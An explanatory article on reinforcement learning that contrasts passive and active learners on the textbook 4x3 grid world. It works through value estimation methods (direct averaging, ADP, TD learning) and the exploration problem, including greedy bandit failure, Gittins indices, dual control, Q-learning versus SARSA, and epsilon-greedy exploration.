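# Passive and Active Learners: Learning a Utility Function by Watching or by Acting, and the Exploration Problem

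## What passive and active learners are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn which situations are good and what to do in them. An active learner chooses the actions that produce its data, while a passive learner does not.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig draw the distinction in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and many university courses have adopted it. In wording that the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (2011) share with the textbook, a passive learner "simply watches the world going by" and learns from this how good each situation is. An active learner must also choose actions, using what it has learned so far. A "problem generator", part of Russell and Norvig's general design for a learning agent, can propose that it explore unknown parts of the environment to learn about them,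 even when another action looks better at the moment.

A passive learner does not choose its own actions, so someone else must. French, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Western Australia, points out that a passive learner may have a designer who suggests different ways of behaving for it to evaluate, while an active learner tries to do the whole job. A passive learner takes no risks, but it sees only what whoever is acting happens to do. An active learner can try other actions to find out what they lead to, though it bears the consequences of its bad guesses.

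### A small world to learn in

The textbook's standard example, introduced in the chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, is a board four squares wide and three high, small enough to check by hand. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. A wall fills (2,2). The two exits are (4,3), in the top right corner, which is worth +1, and (4,2), directly below it, which is worth −1. Entering either one ends the trial. Every other square has a reward of −0.04, so an agent that reaches the +1 exit after ten steps has a total of 0.6. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips at right angles with probability 0.1 for each side. If it bumps into the wall or the edge, it stays where it is.

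A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, here a square on the board, and an *action* is one of the four moves. The *transition model* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This probability doesn't depend on how the agent reached $s$. The *reward function* $R(s)$ gives a number for each step and so defines the goal. Together, these four make up a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model for a series of decisions with uncertain results.

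A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. A policy is more useful than a fixed list of moves because moves can slip, and a policy gives an action for whatever square the agent ends up on. Up, Up, Right, Right, Right would be a perfect plan if every move worked, but on this board it reaches the +1 exit with a probability of only 0.32776, which is $0.8^5$ plus a tiny chance of getting there by slipping round the other way.

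The best policy from the start goes up the left side and then along the top. At (3,1), in the bottom row, it turns left and takes the long way round, because the short way up runs right beside the −1 exit. That choice depends on the reward for each step. If the reward were between −0.4278 and −0.085, the shortcut would be worth the risk. If it were below −1.6284, the agent would do best to leave by the nearest exit, even the bad one. If it were positive, the best policy would avoid both exits forever. With a deadline, the best move also depends on the time left. An agent at (3,1) with only three moves left has to go up, since the long way takes too many steps. The usual assumption is that there is no deadline, so the agent can choose its best move from its current state alone.

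### The value of a state

Reward is what the agent gets now. Value is what it can expect from now on. The *value function*, which Russell and Norvig call the utility function, is the expected total future reward from each state under a given policy:

$$U^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(S_t)\right], \qquad S_0 = s$$

Here $S_t$ is the state after $t$ steps under $\pi$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. When $\gamma$ is below 1, even an endless run has a finite total, which is at most $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ if no reward exceeds $R_{max}$. On the board, $\gamma = 1$, so rewards are not discounted. The total is still finite for any policy that is certain to reach an exit eventually.

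From this definition follows the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a fixed policy it states that the value of a state is the state's own reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, U^{\pi}(s')$$

There is one such equation for each state. With $n$ states that makes $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, which ordinary algebra can solve. For the best policy on the board the solution looks like this:

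| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | +1 |
| Row 2 | 0.762 | wall | 0.660 | −1 |
| Row 1 | 0.705 | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

The policy at the start square is Up, so the right-hand side is −0.04 + 0.8 × 0.762 + 0.1 × 0.705 + 0.1 × 0.655 = 0.7056, which agrees with the table up to rounding. The square's own value, 0.705, is in the sum because a slip to the left hits the edge and leaves the agent where it was.

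These values depend on the policy. If the agent goes up at (3,1) instead of left and the rest of the policy stays the same, solving the equations again lowers the value of (3,1) from 0.611 to about 0.59. The value of (4,1), from which the policy leads to (3,1), drops from 0.388 to about 0.37. The other squares keep their values because the agent can't reach either square from them under this policy.

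The values in the table assume that rewards belong to squares. In *MDP*, an implementation of the same board, rewards belong to moves, and the move into an exit earns +1 or −1 without the usual charge. For example, one run goes from (1,1) up to (1,3), slips back to (1,2), returns to (1,3) and then crosses the top row to the good exit. It passes through seven squares before the exit, so with rewards on squares it is charged 0.04 seven times and earns a total of 0.72. With rewards on moves, it earns 0.76 because the last move isn't charged.

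An agent that knew the transition model and the reward function could calculate all of this without taking a step. An agent that knows neither has to learn. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Tanimoto, Klein and Abbeel give this task to a passive learner, which receives a fixed policy and has to work out the state values from the experience that the policy produces. The methods for doing so differ mainly in how much they use the Bellman equation.

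An active learner starts out just as ignorant, but it is after something else, the values under the best policy. Those satisfy a different Bellman equation:

$$U(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s')$$

The maximum is taken over all actions, including those the agent has never tried, which is why exploration becomes a problem. A passive learner that starts at (1,1) and follows the best policy will never see (3,1) or (4,1), however many trials it gets, because no slip on that route leads there. It doesn't need to see them to judge the policy from the start square. But an agent that had to discover whether the bottom row offers a better route would have to visit those squares.

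An agent that chooses its own actions can also use a second kind of value function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the expected total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. If the agent has only state values, it needs a transition model to work out which action is likely to lead to a good state. With action values, it can compare the actions directly.

### Passive, offline and off-policy

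Two other pairs of terms are easy to confuse with passive and active. *Offline* learning works from a fixed record, while *online* learning continues as new data arrive from interaction. *On-policy* data come from the policy the learner is currently training or evaluating, and *off-policy* data come from a different one. Hajishirzi, in *Reinforcement Learning*, rightly lists online versus batch (offline) and active versus passive as separate distinctions, since the first concerns whether new data arrive and the second concerns who chooses the actions.

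The passive learner that Tanimoto and colleagues describe is also online. It is "along for the ride", with no say in what happens, but they stress that it takes real actions in the world.

Q-learning shows that an off-policy algorithm need not be offline. After each step, it moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward plus the value of the *best* next action, whichever action the agent takes next. It is off-policy because it learns about the best policy while the agent follows a different one. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) classes it as online because it learns as the agent acts. The same survey places DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, between online and offline because it collects experience as it goes, stores it, and learns from samples of the stored experience.

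Researchers have tried to fix these labels because they cause confusion. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, notes that off-policy algorithms often keep collecting data, so some people say "fully off-policy" when they mean that no new data come in. "Batch" is also ambiguous, because it can mean collecting a batch, learning from it and then collecting another. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses "offline" to avoid this ambiguity.

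On the board, the three pairs combine like this:

| What the learner does | Who chooses | New data? | Whose data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed policy and estimates that policy's values | Passive | Online | On-policy |
| Estimates the same values from a saved log of that policy's trials | Passive | Offline | On-policy |
| Uses the saved log to look for a better policy | Passive | Offline | Off-policy |
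| Runs Q-learning while someone else picks moves at random | Passive | Online | Off-policy |
| Runs Q-learning and picks its own moves, with some experiments | Active | Online | Off-policy |
| Picks its own moves and estimates the values of behaving in just that way, experiments included | Active | Online | On-policy |

Every offline learner is passive, because it learns from a fixed record and cannot choose what goes into it. This is why no row is both active and offline. Many passive learners are online, however. The learner that searches a log for a better policy does more than the textbook's passive learner, which only evaluates the policy it has, but it has no more control over its data.

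A passive learner can still learn to act well if it watches someone who explores enough, such as the random mover in the fourth row. Tanimoto and colleagues call it an "amazing result" that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy even if the agent acts badly, provided that the behaviour explores enough and the updates shrink at a suitable rate. The learner does not have to do the exploring itself. Someone moving at random would eventually try every move on every square of this little board, and a Q-learner watching them would end up with the best policy. However, a passive learner depends on whatever exploration the mover happens to do, and on a larger board a random mover might take a hopelessly long time.

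"Active learning", in which a classifier chooses examples and requests their labels, is a separate subject because requesting a label does not change the situation the learner will face next. In course notes at the University of Alberta, Schuurmans lists whether a learner affects its next situation separately from whether it chooses its inputs.

### Two senses of "learning a utility function"

So far, the agent has observed its rewards and learned values from them. For example, it sees −0.04 on square after square and eventually estimates that (1,1) is worth 0.705. "Learning a utility function" can also mean learning what the rewards should be when nobody has given the agent a reward function, for instance from people's behavior or stated preferences. This kind of learner can also be passive or active.

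Suppose a learner watches a person walk around the board, sees no numbers, and notices that the person turns left at (3,1). If the person is walking optimally, the penalty for each step cannot be between 0.085 and 0.4278, because the shortcut would then be better. Penalties of 0.04 and 0.01 both fit what the learner saw, but they lead to different moves at (3,2) and (4,1), the two ordinary squares that border the bad exit. At (3,2), a person with a penalty of 0.04 goes straight up and risks slipping into the exit, while a person with a penalty of 0.01 keeps pushing left against the wall until a slip carries them up or down to safety. At (4,1), the first person goes left, again at some risk, and the second keeps pushing down against the edge of the board until a slip carries them left. A learner that can only watch will not find out which penalty applies unless the walk happens to pass through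 one of those two squares.

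## Learning the value of states by watching

Suppose a learner watches an agent follow the best policy on the board. The learner knows the policy but not the transition model or the reward function, and it has to estimate the value of each square from the moves and rewards it sees. Russell and Norvig describe three methods for the task. Their textbook pages, which Svoboda's lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* reproduce, begin with the run described earlier, in which the agent slips once from (1,3) back to (1,2):

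(1,1) → (1,2) → (1,3) → (1,2) → (1,3) → (2,3) → (3,3) → (4,3)

### Averaging the returns

The simplest method is to wait until the trial ends and look back. The *return* from a visit to a square is the total reward from that visit to the end of the trial. From (1,1) it is 1 − 7 × 0.04 = 0.72, the total for the whole run. Each later visit has one charge fewer ahead of it:

| Visit | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (2,3) | (3,3) | (4,3) |
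|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1 |

*Direct utility estimation*, also called Monte Carlo estimation, estimates the value of a square as the average of its returns so far. The trial gives (1,2) two samples, 0.76 and 0.84, which average 0.80. It gives (1,3) the samples 0.80 and 0.88, which average 0.84. Some versions count only the first visit to a square in each trial, which gives estimates of 0.76 for (1,2) and 0.80 for (1,3). The returns from first visits in separate trials are independent, and their average is unbiased and converges to the true value as the number of trials grows. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials.

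The method is easy to program and needs no knowledge of how the board works, but it estimates each square's value separately. An example from Tanimoto, Klein and Abbeel's *Reinforcement Learning* shows the error this can cause. Two of four recorded episodes start at square B and two at square E. Both squares lead straight to C, and from there the agent reaches a +10 exit three times and a −10 exit once. Each move, including the one from C to an exit, has a reward of −1. Both episodes from B end at the +10 exit, so B gets a value of 8. One of the two from E ends at the −10 exit, so E gets −2. But the values of B and E must be equal, because both squares lead to C with the same reward. The average return from C over all four episodes is 4, which would put both B and E at 3.

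### Learning a model and solving it

*Adaptive dynamic programming*, or ADP, uses these links between squares. The learner counts where each move leads, turns the counts into estimated probabilities, and puts those into the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. After the first trial, it has seen two moves up from (1,2), both of which reached (1,3). It has seen two moves right from (1,3), one of which reached (2,3). With 0.92 for (2,3), the equations for the two squares are:

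$$U(1,2) = -0.04 + U(1,3)$$

$$U(1,3) = -0.04 + 0.5\,U(1,2) + 0.5 \times 0.92$$

Their solution is 0.76 for (1,2) and 0.80 for (1,3). Both are lower than the averages over all visits because, in the learned model, half of all moves right from (1,3) slip, and an agent that has slipped once may slip again.

The textbook's second trial is (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,3), (3,3), (3,2), (3,3), (4,3). The agent has now moved right from (1,3) three times and succeeded twice, so its estimated probability of reaching (2,3) rises from 1/2 to 2/3, still below the true value of 0.8.

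*Reinforcement Learning Part 1*, lecture notes by Gao (2021), gives a smaller example in which one observation changes the estimated values of two states. The states are two squares, one above the other. The upper square has a +1 exit to its right, and the lower square has a −1 exit to its right. The policy moves down from the upper square and right from the lower one, and the discount factor is 0.9. The learner has seen each move five times, with three going the intended way and one slipping to each side. The Bellman equations then give −0.345 for the upper square and −0.783 for the lower. Next, the agent successfully moves down once more. The estimated chance of success at the upper square goes from 3/5 to 4/6, and the values become −0.438 and −0.803. The lower square's value falls even though the learner has seen nothing new there, because a slip from the lower square can lead back to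 the upper one.

ADP converges because the observed frequencies approach the true probabilities, as long as the agent keeps returning to the squares in question. But solving the equations too early can fail. Three moves into the first trial, the agent is back at (1,2). The learner has seen one move from (1,2), which led to (1,3), and one from (1,3), which led back to (1,2). In the learned model, the agent goes back and forth forever and loses 0.04 on each move, so without discounting the equations have no solution. An exercise in the textbook's chapter *Reinforcement Learning* deals with this problem. The learner can avoid it by solving the equations only at the end of a trial, because by then it has seen a way out of every square the agent visited.

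### Adjusting one estimate at a time

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, uses the links between squares without a model. Arthur Samuel's checkers program and a few other systems had already used versions of it when Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set it out as a general method and proved that it converges in some special cases. Conventional methods learn from the difference between a prediction and the final outcome. Sutton proposed learning from the difference between one prediction and the next. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, the learner adjusts the value of the square the agent has just left:

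$$U(s) \leftarrow U(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma U(s') - U(s)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at $s$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves towards its target, $r + \gamma U(s')$.

For example, the averages from the first trial are 0.84 for (1,3) and 0.92 for (2,3). In the second trial, the agent moves from (1,3) to (2,3). The target is −0.04 + 0.92 = 0.88, so the old estimate for (1,3) looks 0.04 too low. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 it rises to 0.86, and with $\alpha$ = 0.1 it rises to 0.844. The learner makes this change without waiting for the trial to end.

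The 0.92 in the target is itself an estimate from a single trial. *Bootstrapping* means updating one estimate of value towards another estimate instead of towards an observed outcome. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes TD learning as combining bootstrapping, as in dynamic programming, with learning from sampled experience, as in direct estimation. Bootstrapping can spread errors from one estimate to the next. Here, the true value of (2,3) is 0.868, so 0.92 is too high, and the update has moved (1,3) further from its true value of 0.812.

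Over many moves such errors shrink. To see why, suppose the table already holds the true values. From (1,3), the agent reaches (2,3) eight times in ten, which gives a target of 0.828. One time in ten it bumps into the top edge and stays, for a target of 0.772, and one time in ten it slips down, for a target of 0.722. The average of these targets, weighted by how often they occur, is 0.812. On average, the upward and downward adjustments therefore cancel out and the estimate stays at the true value. The learner never calculates the probabilities, because likely moves happen more often and so already count for more.

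Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* notes that TD learning with a table converges to the correct values under proper conditions. The agent has to keep visiting every square being evaluated, and the learning rate has to shrink at a suitable speed. The usual requirement is that the learning rates for each square have an infinite sum while the squared rates have a finite sum, as with $\alpha = 1/n$ on the $n$-th visit. The adjustments are then large enough in total to overcome any bad starting value, but shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. With a small constant $\alpha$, the estimates end up fluctuating around the correct values. These results assume a table and data from the policy being evaluated. Bootstrapping can become unstable when the learner approximates the values and uses another policy's data.

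A TD learner that starts with every value at 0 learns slowly at first. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the first trial raises (3,3) to 0.48 but leaves every earlier square slightly below zero, because the agent moved directly to the exit only from (3,3). In the second trial, the effect of the exit's reward reaches (2,3). If every trial takes the direct route, it reaches the start square in the fifth.

A variant called TD(λ) passes information back to earlier squares faster. The learner keeps a trace for each square the agent has visited and corrects all these squares in proportion to their traces. Each trace is multiplied by $\lambda$ with every move (and by $\gamma$, if there is discounting). With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the correction at the end of the first trial is half as large for (2,3) as for (3,3), and 1/64 as large for (1,1). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the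 method as a bridge between the one-step rule above ($\lambda$ = 0) and the full returns of direct estimation ($\lambda$ = 1).

### Data and computation

After the textbook's two trials, the three methods have produced these estimates:

| Square | True value | Average of all returns | ADP | TD from zero, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.705 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.05 |
| (1,2) | 0.762 | 0.79 | 0.76 | −0.06 |
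| (1,3) | 0.812 | 0.83 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| (2,3) | 0.868 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| (3,3) | 0.918 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| (3,2) | 0.660 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

ADP's estimates are within about 0.015 of the true values everywhere except at (3,2), beside the bad exit. Neither trial ended at that exit, so the data contain no evidence of the danger. Under this policy, only about one trial in 73 ends there, and even after fifty trials, a learner using any of the three methods has an even chance of never having seen it happen.

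Extra assumptions can help a little. *Passive Learning*, a set of lecture slides, suggests assuming that a move has the same chance of slipping on every square. The learner could then pool all fourteen moves it has seen. Twelve went as intended and two slipped to the right of the agent's heading, so the learner would expect a move up from (3,2) to slip into (4,2) sometimes, but it still wouldn't know that (4,2) has a reward of −1.

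ADP's accuracy requires more computation. It solves a whole system of equations again after each move, while TD learning changes one number, according to the slides. The standard way of solving $n$ linear equations takes a number of steps proportional to $n^3$, according to the 2011 lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*. This is trivial for the nine ordinary squares of the board, but a million states would take around $10^{18}$ steps. The table of transition probabilities could also have up to $10^{12}$ entries, whereas TD learning needs only one value per state. Starting from the previous solution reduces the work of finding each new one, since a single move rarely changes the model much.

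The TD column looks poor because the learner used each move only once. If it stored the two trials and replayed them with a small learning rate until the table stopped changing, it would reach the values in the ADP column without building a model. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) study when this version of TD learning needs less data than averaging returns.

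In their main example, a shop tests 100 designs for a web page. Visitors who click go on to a checkout page that is the same for every design. Suppose 1,000 people see each design, 5% of them click, and 4% of those who click buy. Direct estimation then bases each design's estimate on about two sales. TD learning multiplies each design's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from all 5,000 people who got that far. The TD estimates are biased if the design affects what people do at the checkout. The learner could avoid this bias by treating the checkout as a different state for each design, but then it couldn't pool data across designs, and its estimates would be the same as direct averages.

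Cheikhi and Russo turn this into an exact result. With enough data, the mean squared error of TD learning divided by that of averaging returns from first visits approaches

$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\, \frac{E[N(s \to s')]}{E[N(s')]}$$

where $N(s')$ is the number of visits to $s'$ in a trial and $N(s \to s')$ is the number that come after the agent has reached $s$. The fraction is thus the share of visits to $s'$ that direct estimation can use when it values $s$. The weights $\mu_s$ add up to 1, and they are largest for states that the agent often visits after $s$ and where the outcome of the next move varies most.

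This ratio differs greatly from square to square. At (1,1) it is exactly 1. TD learning has no advantage there because every trial starts at (1,1), so direct estimation already uses all the data. At (2,1) the ratio is about 0.12. Only one trial in nine slips into (2,1), but the agent then returns to (1,1) and continues like every other trial, so TD learning can use data from all the trials to estimate the value of (2,1). At (3,2) the ratio is about 0.98, even though just as few trials go there. Most of the uncertainty at (3,2) is about slipping into the bad exit, and only visits to (3,2) can reduce it.

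TD learning can be much more accurate than direct estimation when paths often merge. Cheikhi and Russo simulated random processes of 120 steps with five possible states at each step. With 2,000 recorded runs, TD learning's error was about five times smaller than direct estimation's. For the *difference* in value between two starting states, it was up to 100 times smaller. Once two paths reach the same state, TD learning uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels out of the difference. This matters because choosing between actions depends on differences in value.

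TD learning can also beat direct estimation when it uses each move only once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites Sutton's experiment with a random walk along five states, in which TD learning converged faster and with less data. The survey explains that TD learning accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. A full return includes the randomness of every move until the end, while a TD target includes the randomness of only one. The TD target is biased because it relies on a current estimate, but the bias shrinks as the estimates improve.

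Robotics researchers still choose between training on final outcomes and training on temporal-difference (TD) targets. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model to estimate, at each moment of a robot's attempt at a task, the probability that the attempt will succeed. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, TD targets gave estimates that were much more consistent over time than final outcomes did.

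Early theory mostly described what happens as the amount of data grows without limit, so it gives little guidance on how much data a learner needs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer results for finite amounts of data. Methods that learn a model, as ADP does, can reach the best possible data efficiency even when data are very scarce, but they need more memory and computation. Many classical model-free methods are less efficient than this in some cases. Researchers don't yet know whether any model-free method can match the model-based ones in every case and still use less memory.

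### The limit of watching one policy

All three methods learn the value of the policy the agent follows, even if that policy is bad, and more data does not change this. To improve on the policy, the learner would have to know where other moves lead and how good the resulting squares are. A summary in Virginia Tech's course slides *Active Reinforcement Learning* shows that only ADP learns transition probabilities. ADP learns them only for the moves it has seen. Estimating action values instead would not solve the problem, because a policy that always makes the same move on a square provides data on only that move. Even Q-learning, which tries to learn the values of the best policy, needs data on the other moves.

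If the agent's first move slips to the right, it lands in (2,1). The policy moves left there, and the learner eventually finds that the square is worth 0.655. Left is the better move, because moving right once and then following the policy would be worth only 0.58. On a second board, identical except that (3,1) is a +1 exit, moving right at (2,1) would be worth 0.89, and left would be the wrong move. But trials from (1,1) under this policy never reach (3,1), so they look the same on both boards, and the learner ends up with the same table. If it assumes that all moves slip alike, it can infer that a move right from (2,1) would usually lead to (3,1), but not what the agent would find there.

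## The exploration problem and the rules for choosing what to try

An active learner can visit (3,1), but it has to decide when the visit is worth the time and reward it may give up. The simplest plan is to estimate values as before and always take the action with the highest estimated value so far. Researchers call this *greedy* behaviour, or pure exploitation, and it can fail even in a world with only one state.

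### How a greedy agent gets stuck

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives nothing, for an average of 0.8. Researchers call such a problem a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine, and call the options *arms*. The agent knows A's reward but nothing about B. It tries B first and switches to A if the average reward it has observed from B ever falls below 0.5.

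The average falls below 0.5 as soon as B has failed more often than it has succeeded. Let $x$ be the probability that this ever happens. The first try fails with probability 0.2, which puts the average below 0.5 immediately. If the first try succeeds, the failures have to draw level with the successes and then get ahead by one, and each of these steps has probability $x$. So $x = 0.2 + 0.8x^2$, which has the solutions 1/4 and 1. Since B succeeds more often than it fails, the right solution is 1/4.

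One agent in four therefore abandons the better arm permanently, and four-fifths of those do so after a single unlucky try. More experience with A doesn't help them, because A's rewards contain no information about B. An agent can correct an overestimate of an arm because it keeps using that arm, but it never corrects an underestimate that makes it stop.

An agent stuck on A loses 0.3 per step compared with always choosing B, so the average long-run loss over all such agents is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 per step. *Regret* is the reward lost, summed over time, compared with always acting optimally. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) defines it as

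$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_t) \right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent uses in round $t$, and $V$ is the expected reward of a policy in one round. The greedy agent's expected regret grows in proportion to $T$ and reaches about 75,000 after a million steps. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and this is the usual minimum that researchers ask of a learner.

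More data at the start reduces the danger. If the agent has to try B ten times before it may give up, the probability of abandoning it falls from 25% to about 1.5%. But *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that such failures remain substantially likely even after many initial samples, and even for mildly optimistic agents. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) reports that when the arms are close in value, the failure probability can shrink as slowly as one over the square root of the number of initial samples. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much data. The agents in that work are people who each choose once, after seeing how earlier choices turned out, much as customers read reviews. Nobody wants to retry a badly reviewed product, so the whole group can get stuck like a single greedy agent.

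Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, showed exactly when this can happen if the agent knows a finite list of possible worlds. Suppose B is worth 0.8 in the true world and 0.3 in another possible world, while A is worth 0.5 in both. An agent that comes to believe it is in the other world plays only A, and A's rewards fit both worlds equally well. They call the other world a "decoy". If a decoy exists, a greedy agent with one initial sample of each arm has some chance, possibly a very small one, of getting stuck forever. If there is no decoy, the greedy agent succeeds. For example, an agent that knows the two averages add up to 1.3 can work out B's value from A's. But without a decoy the problem is easy enough that any reasonable algorithm would succeed too.

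### What an experiment is worth

Exploring can give up more immediate reward than it later gains. Suppose the safe arm still gives a reward of 0.5, and a new arm either always gives 1, with probability 0.3, or always gives 0. Trying the new arm once shows which kind it is, but yields 0.3 on average instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.2. With probability 0.3 the agent then gains an extra 0.5 on every later step, which is worth 0.15 per step on average. With one later step left, the experiment loses 0.05 on average. With two it gains 0.1, and with nine it gains 1.15. The information is valuable only because it can change what the agent does later, so an agent near the end of its task should explore less than one that has just started.

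An agent can make this trade-off exactly by planning over its beliefs. It treats what it knows as part of its state, so an experiment moves it from one state of knowledge to another, and it solves the Bellman equation for this larger problem. If an arm pays either 0 or 1, for example, the agent can represent its belief about the arm by two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 1 if it considers all payment rates equally likely. It expects the next try to pay with probability $a/(a+b)$, then adds one to $a$ if the arm pays or to $b$ if it doesn't. The resulting plan automatically includes the right amount of exploration, given the agent's initial beliefs.

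The trouble is the number of beliefs. With ten such arms and 100 tries, there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ possible tallies of successes and failures. John Gittins found a way round this for one class of problems. The *Gittins index* of an arm is the safe payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between trying the arm and taking the safe payment for ever. For the new arm above, with discount factor $\gamma$, the index $g$ solves

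$$\frac{g}{1-\gamma} = 0.3 \times \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + 0.7 \times \frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.9 the index is 0.81. The arm's average reward is only 0.3, but it's worth trying instead of any safe arm with a reward below 0.81. The best policy always chooses the arm with the highest index. The agent can calculate each arm's index separately, so the ten-arm problem splits into ten small ones, each with 5,151 tallies up to the hundredth try.

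*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows with a small example that looking one step ahead is not enough. An agent already has an offer of 10 and may open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise nothing. The agent may keep only one prize. If it could open just one box, it should choose box 1, for an average gain of 1 after the cost, against 0.6 for box 2. But because it can open the other box if the first is empty, it should start with box 2, which gives an average of 11.4 after costs, against 11.3 for starting with box 1. The Gittins indices, 13 for box 2 and 12 for box 1, give this order.

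This method requires the arms to be independent and each arm to stay unchanged while the agent uses the others. Neither is true on the board, because a move changes the agent's square and therefore what it can try next.

Control engineers met the same problem in machines whose behaviour they didn't fully know. Alexander Feldbaum named it *dual control* in 1960, because the controller has to steer the system and learn about it at the same time. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with about the simplest system possible:

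$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \text{noise}$$

The controller chooses the push $u_k$ to bring $x$ to zero, but $b$, the strength of its pushes, is unknown. Take $a = 1$ and $x = 1$, and suppose the controller estimates $b$ as 1 with a variance of 9. The noise variance is 1, and there is no penalty for pushing. A controller that treats its estimate as the truth chooses $u = -1$. This happens to reduce the variance of its estimate from 9 to 0.9, although the controller did not push in order to learn. A cautious controller accounts for its uncertainty, but only over the next step, and chooses $u = -0.1$. The variance of its estimate falls only to about 8.3, so it learns very little and remains cautious. In extreme cases it stops acting altogether, which engineers call the "turn-off phenomenon".

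A controller that plans two steps ahead will push the system to learn about it. But even in this small example, the expected cost of a two-step plan has no closed-form expression, and Klenske and Hennig describe optimal dual control as "practically unsolvable for most cases". Practical exploration rules are therefore approximations.

### From valuing states to valuing actions

To apply any of these rules, the agent has to compare actions, and without a transition model it needs action values for that. It can learn them with the same kind of update as in temporal-difference learning. For Q-learning, the rule is

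$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

*SARSA*, which takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Q-learning and SARSA differ when the agent experiments. Suppose the agent's table already holds the correct values for the board. It moves right from (2,3) to (3,3), where the best move, right, is worth 0.918. It experiments by moving down instead, which is worth 0.675. Q-learning uses the value of the best move, so it updates the value of moving right from (2,3) towards −0.04 + 0.918 = 0.878. SARSA uses the value of the move the agent actually made, so it updates towards −0.04 + 0.675 = 0.635.

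SARSA therefore learns the value of the agent's actual behavior, including its experiments. A SARSA agent that often experiments will learn low values for squares next to a dangerous exit and will stay further away. Q-learning finds the best policy for an agent that no longer experiments, but an agent that follows this policy while still experimenting may earn low rewards. The difference between the two methods disappears if the agent gradually stops experimenting.

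### Random actions that fade

The most common rule is *ε-greedy* exploration. With probability $\varepsilon$ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action that looks best. A variant, *Boltzmann* exploration, picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\eta)$, so actions with higher estimates are more likely. The temperature $\eta$ sets how random the choice is.

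With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, an agent choosing between A and B never permanently abandons B. Once it knows that B is better, it still picks A on 5% of steps, for an average loss of 0.015 per step. That is a fifth of the greedy agent's average loss, but it never ends. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ over time removes this loss, provided that $\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink too fast. If $\varepsilon = 1/t$ on step $t$, the agent makes about 14 random choices in the first million steps and will keep making more. If $\varepsilon = 1/t^2$, it makes fewer than two on average however long it runs, so it can again get stuck on A.

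The convergence guarantee for Q-learning with a table extends to SARSA if the share of random actions also fades to zero, but it applies only in the long run. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that for bandits, a well-chosen $\varepsilon$ gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$, while the best methods achieve $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the regret is 10,000 with the first rate and 1,000 with the second.

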